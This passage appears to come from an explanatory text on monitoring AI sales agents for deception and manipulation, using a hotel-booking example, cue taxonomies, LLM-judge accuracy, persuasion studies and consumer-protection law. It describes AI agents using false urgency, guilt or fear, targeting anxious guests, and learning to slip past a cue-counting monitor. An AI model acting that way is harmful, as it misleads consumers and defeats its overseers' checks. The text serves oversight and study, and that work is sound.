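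The FTC's policy statement on food advertising gives the example of crackers with "one-third less fat" than a rival brand. The crackers may contain 2 grams instead of 3, so the claim is true but may suggest a larger difference. Stating both amounts can correct that impression.

Omissions are harder to find because the monitor needs the information that was left out. *RCMN* (2026) tested whether models given only a claim and its context could explain how public messages mislead. The models could often identify readers' likely interpretations and the sender's intent, but they were much less reliable at identifying how a message misled, particularly when the explanation depended on omitted information.

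A fixed rule can save a monitor from having to assess the audience for every message. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration allows "less fat" on a food label only if the food has at least 25% less fat than the one it is compared with, and the FTC applies the same minimum to advertisements that use the phrase without qualification. A monitor can check this with arithmetic. A company can also write its own rules. Stoianov and colleagues had quality assessors review 674 of their agent's answers and turned the recurring errors into 14 yes-or-no checks. One error was failing to say when the bank would pay a bonus.

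The booking site's monitor could combine a record check with a rule that a message calling something free must also state any later charge and when it begins.

| Claim in the hotel message | What the records show | Record check | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms are left at this price | 2 rooms at 120 euros and 38 at 121 | True | Does not apply |
| Most guests add the cover | More than half of bookings include it | True | Does not apply |
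| The cover is free | No charge for 14 days, then 9 euros a month | True when the guest accepts it | Fails: later charge missing |

Suppose the agent's instructions are only to sell rooms and cover, and its reasoning contains nothing about misleading guests. Then the search for an aim to mislead also finds nothing. Only the disclosure rule stops the message, and the monitor can fix that problem by changing "free" to "free for 14 days, then 9 euros a month". The monitor has no rule about rooms at other prices, so the first sentence reaches the father unchanged.

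## Recognising manipulative techniques in text

The first sentence of the hotel message passed the record check and the disclosure rule, but it follows a familiar pattern of a small number, the word "only" and an implied reason to hurry. A monitor can look for that pattern without estimating what guests will believe. It needs a list of manipulative cues (recognisable techniques such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt) and an LLM judge that labels each message with the cues it finds.

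### Where the cues come from

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) set out the taxonomy that Google DeepMind later drew on. They treat rational persuasion and manipulation as two forms of persuasion. They call an AI output manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. They acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

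The taxonomy lists 37 features that can make an AI system more persuasive, grouped under six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and alteration of the choice environment. Many of these features are harmless in themselves. Politeness, for example, is listed because it helps a system build rapport, and tailoring an honest argument to the listener can be kind. A monitor that flagged all 37 features would therefore stop almost every polite sales message.

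Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) cut the list to eight cues for a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics about which cues most threaten people's ability to deliberate for themselves.

| Cue | What it covers | How a booking agent might use it |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offering a reward that the speaker can't ensure and that is very unlikely to come | "Book now and you'll get a free suite." |
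| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing a time limit or creating a sense of scarcity | "You have five minutes to decide." |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or will if they do nothing | "Your children will be so let down." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | "People lose their savings without this cover." |
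| Doubt in environment | Undermining confidence in other people, institutions or media | "Comparison sites just make prices up." |
| Doubt in perception | Undermining someone's memory, abilities or point of view | "You must be misremembering my first price." |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad qualities to an out-group, or blaming it unfairly | "The locals next door will rob you." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person or group | "Everyone sensible takes the cover." |

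The hotel message may contain two of these cues. "Only two rooms left at this price" could count as false urgency or scarcity although it is true, because that cue, despite its name, doesn't require anything to be false. "Most guests add" could count as social conformity pressure. A cue monitor might therefore catch the sentence that the record check missed. It might also flag an accurate warning that a trade fair has filled the hotel from tomorrow, which most guests would want to read. The company could narrow the definition to misleading urgency, but the judge would then need the records, an audience model or both.

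### What the judge does

A typical judge receives the definition of a cue, a few labelled examples and the message, and decides whether the cue is present. More elaborate judges grade the technique. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, each played out over four turns with GPT-4o as the user. Another copy of GPT-4o, the judge, listed the strategies used in each turn, quoted the sentences it relied on, and then scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10. In a monitor, such quotations would let a reviewer see at once what had triggered a flag.

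A judge's instructions can make its scoring stricter. Yue and colleagues told their judge that a single extra empathetic sentence or a seemingly neutral suggestion can be manipulation, and that it should not give a zero lightly. The judge also read the tested model's reasoning and had to give at least one point to any technique the model had planned there and then carried out. A sales monitor with the same instructions would probably flag a lot of ordinary courtesy.

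A judge can also mistake a discussion of manipulation for manipulation. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, built a filter for AI agents that give relationship advice. They tested it on 55 requests from people who wanted to manipulate someone and 55 from people who wanted protection. Without information about which kind of person was asking, the filter blocked 38 replies to would-be manipulators and one to a person seeking protection. That person had asked whether a chat partner's claim to be the only one who understood them was manipulative, and the reply's detailed analysis of the claim triggered the filter. A judge could make the same mistake when a booking agent explains a rival site's countdown timer to a guest, though the filter made only one such error in the 55 requests for protection.

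### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India to measure how often a model uses the eight cues and whether people change their minds when it does. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the intervention. Depending on the study, they rated their support for a policy, split an imaginary investment between a safe and a risky fund, or rated their preference between two food supplements. After the second rating, they could act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

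The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the explicitly steered condition, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In the goal-only condition, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the no-AI condition, participants read cards that favoured one side.

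An LLM judge looked for cues in the public-policy conversations only, because the researchers had validated it only on that subject. These are the results for public policy:

| Result | Explicitly steered | Goal only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Participants who moved strongly further in a direction they already leaned | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Participants who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
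| Participants who signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Participants who donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Both conditions changed opinions and raised petition signing more than the cards did. A monitor that counted cues would have rated the steered conversations far more dangerous, although the two sets of conversations affected people about equally.

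Steering did make a significant difference in three of the twelve comparisons between the two AI conditions across all three subjects: one measure of belief in finance and both in health. In health, participants who talked to the goal-only model were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than those who read the cards. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues explain why the steered model did better.

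Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were correlated with changes in belief and behaviour. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to show less change in both. Maligning other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change in belief. These correlations were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and they don't show that frightening people backfires, because a model may appeal to fear or guilt when a participant is already resisting.

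*CogManip* seems to show the opposite, with the user resisting less when the judge found more manipulation (a correlation of −0.89). However, the user was a language model, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance in a single answer, so finding many manipulative moves may well have led it to score resistance lower. Google DeepMind's study measured what real people thought and did, so it is much better evidence about the effects of manipulation.

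In *CogManip*, emotional blackmail had the strongest link with lower resistance but was rare. The three most frequent strategies were excessive flattery and empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and feigning neutrality. Flattery was weakly linked to lower resistance, pretending to share goals had no significant link, and feigned neutrality was linked to slightly higher resistance.

### Checking the judge against people

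Akbulut and colleagues report two very different results for their judge, depending on the examples used. Its accuracy was 0.948 on clear examples of each cue being present or absent, labelled by two to five university professors who study manipulation and related subjects. Its precision, the share of its flags that matched the professors' labels, was 0.928, and it found 93.8% of the cues they had marked.

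The researchers then assembled a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people, apparently laypeople, labelled each response using written definitions and examples. The updated judge had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699 against their labels, so the labellers disagreed with about three in ten of its flags.

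Experts also reviewed a small sample of the hard cases. They agreed with the judge more than with the laypeople, which the researchers take as a sign that the judge had captured a more stable idea of the cues. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.15 between experts and judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. The judge may be closer to the experts than an untrained person is, but it agreed with them on borderline messages only slightly more than chance would predict.

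Even if the judge performed as well in live use as it did on the clear examples, it would raise many false alarms. Together, the three figures imply that it flagged about 4.6% of the examples without the cue. If one message in 100 contained the cue, then in 10,000 messages the judge would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag about 450, so roughly five flags in six would be mistaken. Checking for all eight cues would add more false alarms.

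For *CogManip*, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two annotators per conversation. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120 out of 150, while most of the judge's totals fell between 20 and 40. Yue and colleagues therefore rescaled each annotator's scores, and the judge's, to the same average and spread. The rescaled human and judge scores correlated at 0.459.

They call this strong evidence that the judge is consistent with people, and cite a very small p-value. The p-value shows only that the correlation is not zero. Squaring 0.459 gives 0.21, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. Rescaling also hides the disagreement about how much manipulation a conversation contains. That disagreement matters for a monitor because it has to act at some particular score.

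Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had even less success in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They wanted a chat window that would warn people when an AI agent used any of 17 manipulative tactics. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure on which 0 means chance) of 0.352 to 0.486. The kappa between an LLM classifier and the researchers was 0.010 to 0.106. The team dropped the classifier and instead made the manipulative agent choose and record its tactic before writing each reply.

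When the labels came from the agent's own plan, participants who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the agent's hidden aim than participants who didn't. So accurate cue labels can protect people, and an agent's plan may be a better source for them than its finished text. However, a company can't count on a sales agent to record its tactics.

### What low agreement means for a label

The disagreement is partly specific to manipulation. When three annotators reviewed Tan and colleagues' replies, their alpha was 0.90 on whether a reply refused the request but 0.49 on whether it helped someone to manipulate. Replacing human annotators with a panel of language models would not remove the disagreement, because models disagree in the same way. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, asked three models to rate software agents that were crossing a simulated New York while other agents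 tried to lure them off course. The models' alpha was 0.648 on how purposefully an agent had travelled but 0.204 on how well it had resisted manipulation.

People often treat the level of agreement between humans as the upper limit for an automated judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Its judge agreed with a human about as well as a second human did, with a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans. Whether that is good enough depends on why the humans disagreed.

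If the annotators were merely careless, a judge could outperform them. Suppose each annotator's score is a true value plus random error, and two annotators correlate at 0.5. A judge that recovered the true value exactly would correlate with either annotator at √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging the scores of more annotators would cancel much of the error and show how good the judge was.

If people disagree because they mean different things by manipulation, there is no true value to estimate. The average depends on who was in the sample, and a judge trained on it learns their mixture of views. The near-zero agreement between Google DeepMind's experts and laypeople suggests that this is at least part of the problem, although the sample was small and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. A stronger model would probably apply a given definition more consistently than GPT-4o does, but it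 could not settle which definition is correct.

An automated label of "manipulative" therefore means that a message fits one company's definition, as one model applies it. A regulator or customer could reasonably judge the same message differently. A company can reduce this problem by asking narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators checked each chatbot response against one specific violation, and kappa rose to 0.76 between humans and 0.71 between humans and the judge. A company could similarly ask, "Does the message give a number of rooms left without saying how many similar rooms are available at other prices?" Two people would nearly always agree on the answer, though they might disagree about whether it indicates manipulation.

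### When facts do the persuading

Even with better labels, cue lists could also miss the most persuasive messages, which may contain none of the cues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. They told each model to use one of eight approaches, including storytelling, moral reframing (tying the argument to the listener's own values), supplying plenty of facts and evidence, and simply being as persuasive as possible.

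The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to persuade. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

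Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other approaches. Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a reward model, a program that predicts which of several candidate replies will persuade most, and used it to choose replies for small and large open models. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive overall, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation and got almost 30% of them wrong.

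The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after they accounted for the total number of claims. A model that makes many factual claims apparently just makes more mistakes.

A monitor with the eight cues would pass most of this material, because a paragraph of statistics doesn't frighten or shame anyone. Passing it is right if the statistics are true and fairly chosen, since El-Sayed and colleagues class supplying evidence as rational persuasion. If the statistics are false, the record check has to catch them, and there are 22 claims to check in a conversation that might otherwise have had five or six. If they are true but one-sided, both checks may fail. Cherry-picking is in El-Sayed and colleagues'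 taxonomy but is not one of the eight cues.

If a company uses the monitor to penalise cues during training but still rewards sales, the agent could learn to replace "Your children will be so let down" with ten facts about the hotel. Guests would probably prefer the facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions, in conversations that people were paid to have, and a shopper on a phone may not read ten facts. Cues such as scarcity may matter more when the decision is small and quick.

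### Wrong whether or not it works

Some people will think this evidence about effects leaves out what is wrong with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, such as a bad purchase, from process harm, which manipulation does by bypassing a person's reasoning. They follow the philosopher Robert Noggle in calling manipulation a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in itself but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. On this view, an agent that tries to frighten a guest into buying insurance wrongs her even if she isn't frightened and doesn't buy it.

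There are also practical arguments for this view. A developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, but not its later effects on users. Those effects vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that persuades people to count calories, which may help one user but harm another who is already underweight. Average results can also hide effects on a minority. For example, an appeal to guilt that irritates most guests may still work on a few anxious ones.

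These arguments support a rule against manipulation better than they support a rule against cues. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires that an output be likely to degrade people's decision-making, so a judge applying it has to predict the effect on an audience. The judge needs to predict little about "You must be misremembering my first price" if the log shows that the guest remembered correctly. "Most guests add our free cancellation cover" requires much more prediction, because the same words could exploit a guest's wish to follow the crowd or tell her something useful about what travellers like her choose.

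Most of the legal tests don't go that far. The FTC's deception test and the general clauses of EU consumer law don't require proof that a technique worked, but its likely effect matters under both. An appeal to guilt without a misleading claim is not deceptive under the FTC's test. A seller accused under the EU clauses could cite Google DeepMind's results as evidence that more cues do not necessarily mean more influence.

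Blacklists come closest to treating the technique as wrong in itself, so the same results would not excuse a listed practice. But the listed practices are narrower than the cues a judge looks for in text. Under the EU's Annex I, a judge that recognises urgent wording must still check whether the time limit is false. India's ban on confirm shaming is the nearest match to the cues of fear and guilt.

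The EU AI Act's ban partly fits the view that the attempt is what matters, because an objective can satisfy it in place of an effect, but its harm condition does not fit that view. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They measured milder effects, partly because seriously harming participants would be unethical. A cue label can therefore help establish one of the Act's conditions, but it can't replace evidence about the decision or the harm.

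## What a model of the audience has to predict

A cue label describes only a message's wording, so a monitor also needs an audience model for the tests that depend on what the audience believes and chooses. Writing the model's predictions as probabilities shows where the legal tests differ and which parts of them no prediction can settle.

### Beliefs and choices

The model first divides the audience into types of recipient. Type *t* makes up a share w_t of the audience, and the shares add up to 1. For a particular false belief *b*, such as "the hotel is nearly full", the model then needs two kinds of probability:

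- p_t(m), the probability that a recipient of type *t* holds the belief after reading message *m*; and
- q_t(b) and q_t(¬b), the probabilities that this recipient books with and without the belief.

Some guests will think the hotel is nearly full whatever the agent writes, perhaps because it is August. To avoid blaming the message for their mistake, the model compares it with a neutral control message, m₀, such as "Rooms are available at 120 euros." The misled share is the difference between the two:

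M = Σ w_t · [p_t(m) − p_t(m₀)].

Materiality depends on whether the belief changes the choice. The difference Δ_t = q_t(b) − q_t(¬b) measures that change for type t. If Δ_t is zero for every type, the belief is false but affects nobody's booking.

Material distortion involves a comparison of choices with and without the message. After reading *m*, a recipient of type *t* books with probability

p_t(m) · q_t(b) + [1 − p_t(m)] · q_t(¬b) = q_t(¬b) + p_t(m) · Δ_t.

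Subtracting the same expression for m₀ removes q_t(¬b). Adding up the types gives the change in bookings:

D = Σ w_t · [p_t(m) − p_t(m₀)] · Δ_t.

This formula assumes that the message affects bookings only through the false belief. A message that shames a guest into buying cover may contain nothing false, so M would be zero even though her decision changed. To measure that effect, the company would have to compare purchases after each message directly. The FTC's deception test concerns M and Δ, while the AI Act's ban can also cover effects that don't depend on a false belief.

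A message with a large D is not necessarily unlawful, since honestly mentioning the other 38 rooms would probably change bookings too.

### The hotel message in invented figures

Suppose that 70% of the booking site's guests read carefully, 25% are in a hurry and 5% are anxious about missing out. These figures, and all the others in this example, are invented. After reading "Only two rooms left at this price", 5% of careful guests, 40% of hurried guests and 80% of anxious guests conclude that the hotel is nearly full. The total is

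0.70 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 3.5% + 10% + 4% = 17.5%.

After the control message, 5% of each type hold the same belief, so the misled share is 12.5%. If the belief raises the probability of booking from 30% to 42%, the booking rate rises by 12.5% of 12 points, or 1.5 points. Among 10,000 guests, the message misleads 1,250 and produces 150 extra bookings.

The result changes completely with the audience that the model represents:

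| Audience in the model | Misled share | Rise in bookings |
|---|---|---|
| All guests | 12.5% | 1.5 points |
| Anxious guests only | 75% | 9 points |
| The typical (careful) guest only | 0% | 0 points |

The second row describes an agent that has learned to send the sentence only to anxious guests. It misleads fewer people, 375 of every 10,000 visitors, because most visitors never see the message. A monitor should divide the number of people misled by the number who received the message. If it divided by all visitors, it would report that 3.75% were misled and might pass the most predatory use of the sentence.

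This also fits the law better, because the FTC judges a targeted message by its effect on a reasonable member of the target group. The preamble to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC*, 2005) similarly refers to the group's average member. It is still unsettled whether guests whom an agent picks out by their behaviour form such a group.

In the third row, the model represents only the typical reader, a careful guest. Careful guests are no more likely to be mistaken after the message than after the control, so the monitor finds nothing wrong. A monitor that considered only the most likely interpretation would make the same error with the full audience, because 82.5% of guests don't conclude that the hotel is nearly full. Finding nothing wrong is a serious fault under the FTC's test, but it may be correct under the EU's average-consumer benchmark, unless a court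 decides that the average guest on a booking site is in a hurry.

### Measuring belief with a copy test

Advertising lawyers have long used copy tests to measure beliefs. The FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002) describes how the agency prepares one for a lawsuit. An expert decides whom to survey and writes the questions. A research firm then recruits suitable consumers, typically in shopping malls. People give more complete answers immediately after seeing the advertisement than one to three days later. For a common consumer product, a test cost $20,000 to $50,000 at the time, excluding survey design.

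Surveys would cost too much to run on every message an agent writes, and the FTC has usually done without them. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, cite a count of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973. In 87.2% of them, the record mentioned no tangible evidence besides the advertisements themselves.

A dispute about plastic shows why a copy test needs a control group. ECM BioFilms sold an additive and advertised plastics containing it as "biodegradable". In 2015 the FTC had to decide whether the word implied that the plastic would break down within five years. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, had asked thousands of internet users one question each. Among those who gave a usable answer about a plastic container with ECM's logo, 56% expected it to decompose within five years, compared with 21% for the same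 container without the logo. The logo accounted for the 35-point difference, and the other 21 points reflected what people already believed about plastic.

The FTC found ECM's claim deceptive, but Commissioner Ohlhausen disagreed about the survey. In *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, she showed that the same data could put the label's effect at 10 points or 52. The lower figure came from asking an identical question about pictures of a plastic bag with and without ECM's logo, and counting every answer. The higher figure came from questions about a water bottle with a generic "biodegradable" label.

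It isn't clear which figure is right. Frederick said the logo in the bag picture was too small for many people to read, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The FTC preferred a version of the question that spelled out the words on the logo, but Ohlhausen objected that respondents might then be reacting to the question instead of the label. A booking site could also get different results depending on whether it asked "How full is this hotel?" or "Does this message mean that the hotel is nearly full?", so it should choose the question before seeing the answers.

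How vague answers are counted also matters. In a telephone survey of 400 people by ECM's own expert, 64% of those who gave a number and a unit of time expected something biodegradable to decompose within five years. The people who expected this were only 23% of all respondents, because many of the others said it depends on the product.

Sample size limits precision too. Frederick collected almost 29,000 answers, but he spread them over about 60 questions, and each of the main comparisons used groups of 200 to 268 people. If the booking site showed the hotel message to 250 travellers and the control to another 250, a measured misled share of 12.5% would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 18%.

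### How many misled people are enough

The ECM majority wrote that 10% to 22% of consumers had counted as a "significant minority" in earlier cases. ECM appealed and lost. In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Stranch (2017), writing for the appeals court, used more cautious estimates of the label's effect, 20 to 36 percentage points depending on the product, and still found them large enough.

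The Lanham Act, a federal law, also lets competitors sue each other over misleading advertising. In the Ninth Circuit case *William H. Morris Co. v. Group W, Inc* (1995), a supplement distributor had sent 300 pharmacies a letter hinting that a rival's product was illegal. The rival could show that eight pharmacists had understood the hint, which the court considered too few. The court added that if the distributor had meant to mislead the pharmacists, it would presume that the distributor had succeeded unless the distributor proved otherwise.

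| Case | Share who took the disputed meaning | Enough? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone tyres (1972), one claim | 1.4% | No | Preston and Richards |
| Dry Ban antiperspirant (1975) | 2–4% | No | Preston and Richards |
| Letter to pharmacies (1995), Lanham Act | Under 3% | No | Ninth Circuit |
| Johnson & Johnson-Merck (1994), Lanham Act | 7.5% | No | Ninth Circuit |
| Rhodes arthritis remedy (1952) | 9% | Yes | Preston and Richards |
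| Telebrands (2005) | 10.5–17.3% | Yes | Stranch |
| Benrus watches (1964) | 14% | Yes | Preston and Richards |
| Firestone tyres (1972), another claim | 15% (or 10%) | Yes | Preston and Richards |
| ECM plastics (2017 appeal) | 20–36 points above control | Yes | Stranch |
| Ford fuel economy (1979) | 42% | Yes | Preston and Richards |

At 12.5%, the hotel message falls among the cases that sellers lost, but the table doesn't establish a threshold. Ohlhausen argues that in the FTC's earlier "significant minority" cases, the commissioners had already found the misleading claim by reading the advertisement and used the survey only to confirm it. The hotel's 12.5% also measures something different from the older figures, which Preston and Richards describe as mostly raw shares, so the hotel's 17.5% would be the fairer comparison.

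Preston and Richards also quote two FTC commissioners, Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey, who wrote in 1984 that the agency had never set a minimum. The commissioners thought 20 or 25% would generally be substantial, but that a smaller share might suffice if people could be physically injured or lose a lot of money. A monitor could likewise lower its threshold as the possible loss rises. It would then be stricter about the cancellation cover than about the room count, because the cover can cost a misled guest far more.

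In the 1980s, advertisers tried to raise the threshold for deception much further. The psychologist Jacob Jacoby and his colleagues showed 2,700 people short television clips and asked them true-or-false questions about them. About 30% of the answers were wrong. As Preston and Richards reconstruct it, the industry argued that people misunderstand 30% of everything, so only errors above that level should count as deception. By that standard, the hotel message, at 17.5%, would not be deceptive.

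The argument confuses misunderstanding with deception. People misunderstand a message when what they believe doesn't match what it says, and they are deceived when what they believe doesn't match what the product is like. A person can understand a false advertisement correctly and still be deceived by it. The 30% is also an average over many clips and questions, so it is a poor guide to how many people would hold one particular belief anyway. In the hotel example that share is 5%, and a control group can measure it.

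### What guests would otherwise have done

A copy test can show what people believe, but materiality and distortion depend on what they would have done without the belief or the message. Nobody can observe this for an individual, since each guest makes the decision only once. In the invented figures, a misled guest has a 42% chance of booking and would otherwise have had a 30% chance. If the belief never puts anyone off, five in seven of the misled guests who book would have booked anyway. The booking records can't show whether the father would have.

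A company can measure the average effect by sending the message to some guests at random and the control to others. With the invented figures, the booking rates would be 32.1% and 30.6%. The company would need about 15,000 guests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large booking site could do this in days, though it would have to send thousands of people a message it suspects of misleading them.

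The same average effect can come from different guests. Suppose the false belief did not affect hurried guests' decisions but raised bookings by 40 points among the anxious guests who held it. Bookings would again rise by 1.5 points overall (5% × 75% × 40), but every extra booking would come from the most anxious 5% of the audience. An experiment that recorded only total sales could not distinguish this case from the original one.

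It also matters which choice the company measures. Booking figures alone would miss guests who merely stopped comparing hotels, and guests who would have cancelled the cover in time if they had known about the charge.

The FTC seldom needs such an experiment, because its staff can usually rely on the presumptions of materiality and on the advertiser's surveys, marketing plans and sales records. The test in EU law is whether a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision, and *Draft guidance* from the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, describes a similar test for many practices in British law.

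How much a message must raise the chance of a decision to meet the "likely" condition is a legal judgement, and the model can only estimate the rise. If "likely" meant "more likely than not", hardly any message would qualify. In the example, even a guest who believes the hotel is nearly full is only 12 percentage points more likely to book. But if any measurable rise were enough, most advertising would meet the condition.

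### Which readings count as reasonable

Even a perfect prediction of an audience's beliefs would not settle what the percentage of people who hold a belief proves. Ohlhausen and the FTC majority disagreed about this even though they had the same surveys. The majority treated the respondents as ordinary adults and therefore as reasonable consumers, so it counted a belief if enough of them shared it. Ohlhausen held that the legal test is whether an interpretation is reasonable, and that the number of people who hold it does not settle that.

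A court can use the same predictions about an audience to judge either the interpretation or the readers. If it judges the interpretation, it makes one decision about everyone who reads "only two rooms left at this price" as "the hotel is nearly full", so the misled share that counts is either 12.5% or zero. If it judges the readers, it might count hurried guests but exclude anxious ones as too suggestible. Hurried guests contribute 8.75 points of the misled share and anxious guests 3.75, so the total would fall to 8.75%, below the range that the FTC majority cited.

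The standard of reasonableness partly concerns how much care people should take to protect themselves. ECM argued that its customers were unreasonable because their idea of biodegradation was unscientific. The FTC replied that consumers can't check such a claim, and that it is not unreasonable to be wrong about a process they have almost certainly never observed. Stranch agreed that scientific accuracy is not the standard. The booking site could argue that its guests don't need scientific knowledge and only have to read three more words. The guests could answer that the site chose to put "only two rooms left" first.

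European courts face the same question when they apply the average-consumer benchmark. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this consumer an imagined legal subject. In their account of the case law, courts expect different levels of attention for different types of product, and a seller who has disclosed everything required can still mislead by giving some facts disproportionate emphasis. They expect national courts to reach different conclusions about when a cognitive bias has distorted a decision. A survey could measure how many guests overlooked "at this price", but not how many should have noticed it.

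The choice of a control message can involve a similar judgement. Ohlhausen noted that about a quarter of respondents thought an ordinary, unlabelled plastic bag would break down within five years, and asked whether its maker is deceiving people by not correcting them. The plain bag misleads nobody when compared with saying nothing, but it might mislead as many as 25% when compared with a bag marked "not biodegradable". A copy test can measure both shares, but whether the maker had a duty to speak is a legal question.

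A developer could train a monitor on past decisions to predict which interpretations a court would accept. Its predictions might be useful for deciding which messages to hold back, but the court could still decide otherwise.

### An audience of one

All of this assumes that many people receive the same message. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*, consumer lawyers warn that personalised online advertising is making that assumption less reliable. The assumption is false when an agent writes to each guest separately.

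The formula still works, but the weights change their meaning. For a crowd, w_t is the share of guests who belong to each type. For one guest, it is the probability that she belongs to it, and the monitor can update that probability as she writes. Suppose she types, "Please be quick, I'm scared it'll sell out", and that 2% of careful guests, 10% of hurried guests and 60% of anxious guests would write something like this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is anxious rises from 5% to 43%, and the probability that the hotel message would mislead her rises from 12.5% to 45%. (If she already thought the hotel was filling up, the message adds less, and the monitor should use a higher control rate for her.)

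A threshold of "a significant minority" can't be applied to a message with only one recipient, so the monitor needs another threshold. If it flagged only messages that were more likely than not to mislead their recipient, an agent could send 10,000 guests one message each, with a 45% chance of misleading each guest, and mislead about 4,500 of them without being flagged. It would be better to treat the agent's way of writing as the practice and add up the probabilities across all its recipients, because the same training and instructions produced all the messages, even though the wording may differ from guest to guest.

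The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would deal with only part of this problem. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health information. It would also ban some harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not contain it.

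Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it may also let a company with no audience model say it didn't know which guests were. That might be harder for a company whose monitor estimated each guest's state of mind. The agent could also use those estimates to choose whom to pressure, so the company would have good reason to keep them from the agent.

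### When software reads the message

The recipient may also be another program. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* describes a hypothetical person who wakes up to find that an AI shopping agent has changed their car insurer and rebooked their holiday overnight. If such an agent reads "Only two rooms left at this price" and books immediately, the guest never sees the message and forms no belief about it.

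Usually, though, the shopping agent will report back before buying, so the monitor has to predict how the agent will interpret the message and then how the guest will interpret the agent's report. An agent that checks every price will find the 38 other rooms, which protects even the father. But even the travel agent will be misled if the shopping agent shortens the message to "hotel almost full", because that leaves out the words that would have warned her.

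The shopping agent's provider and the booking site may then share responsibility. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS says of the provider that under UK law it would be a misleading practice if the agent misinterpreted a retailer's information and so caused the average consumer to make a different decision. It is harder to say whether the booking site would also be liable for a true sentence that software predictably shortens into a false one.

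Software is easier than people to test repeatedly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduces a mock online shop that randomly varies product order, prices, ratings, reviews and promotional badges to find out which of them change an AI agent's choices. A booking site could likewise show the same shopping agent the hotel message and the control hundreds of times, resetting its memory between runs, to estimate how the message changes that agent's choices, which it could not do with the father.

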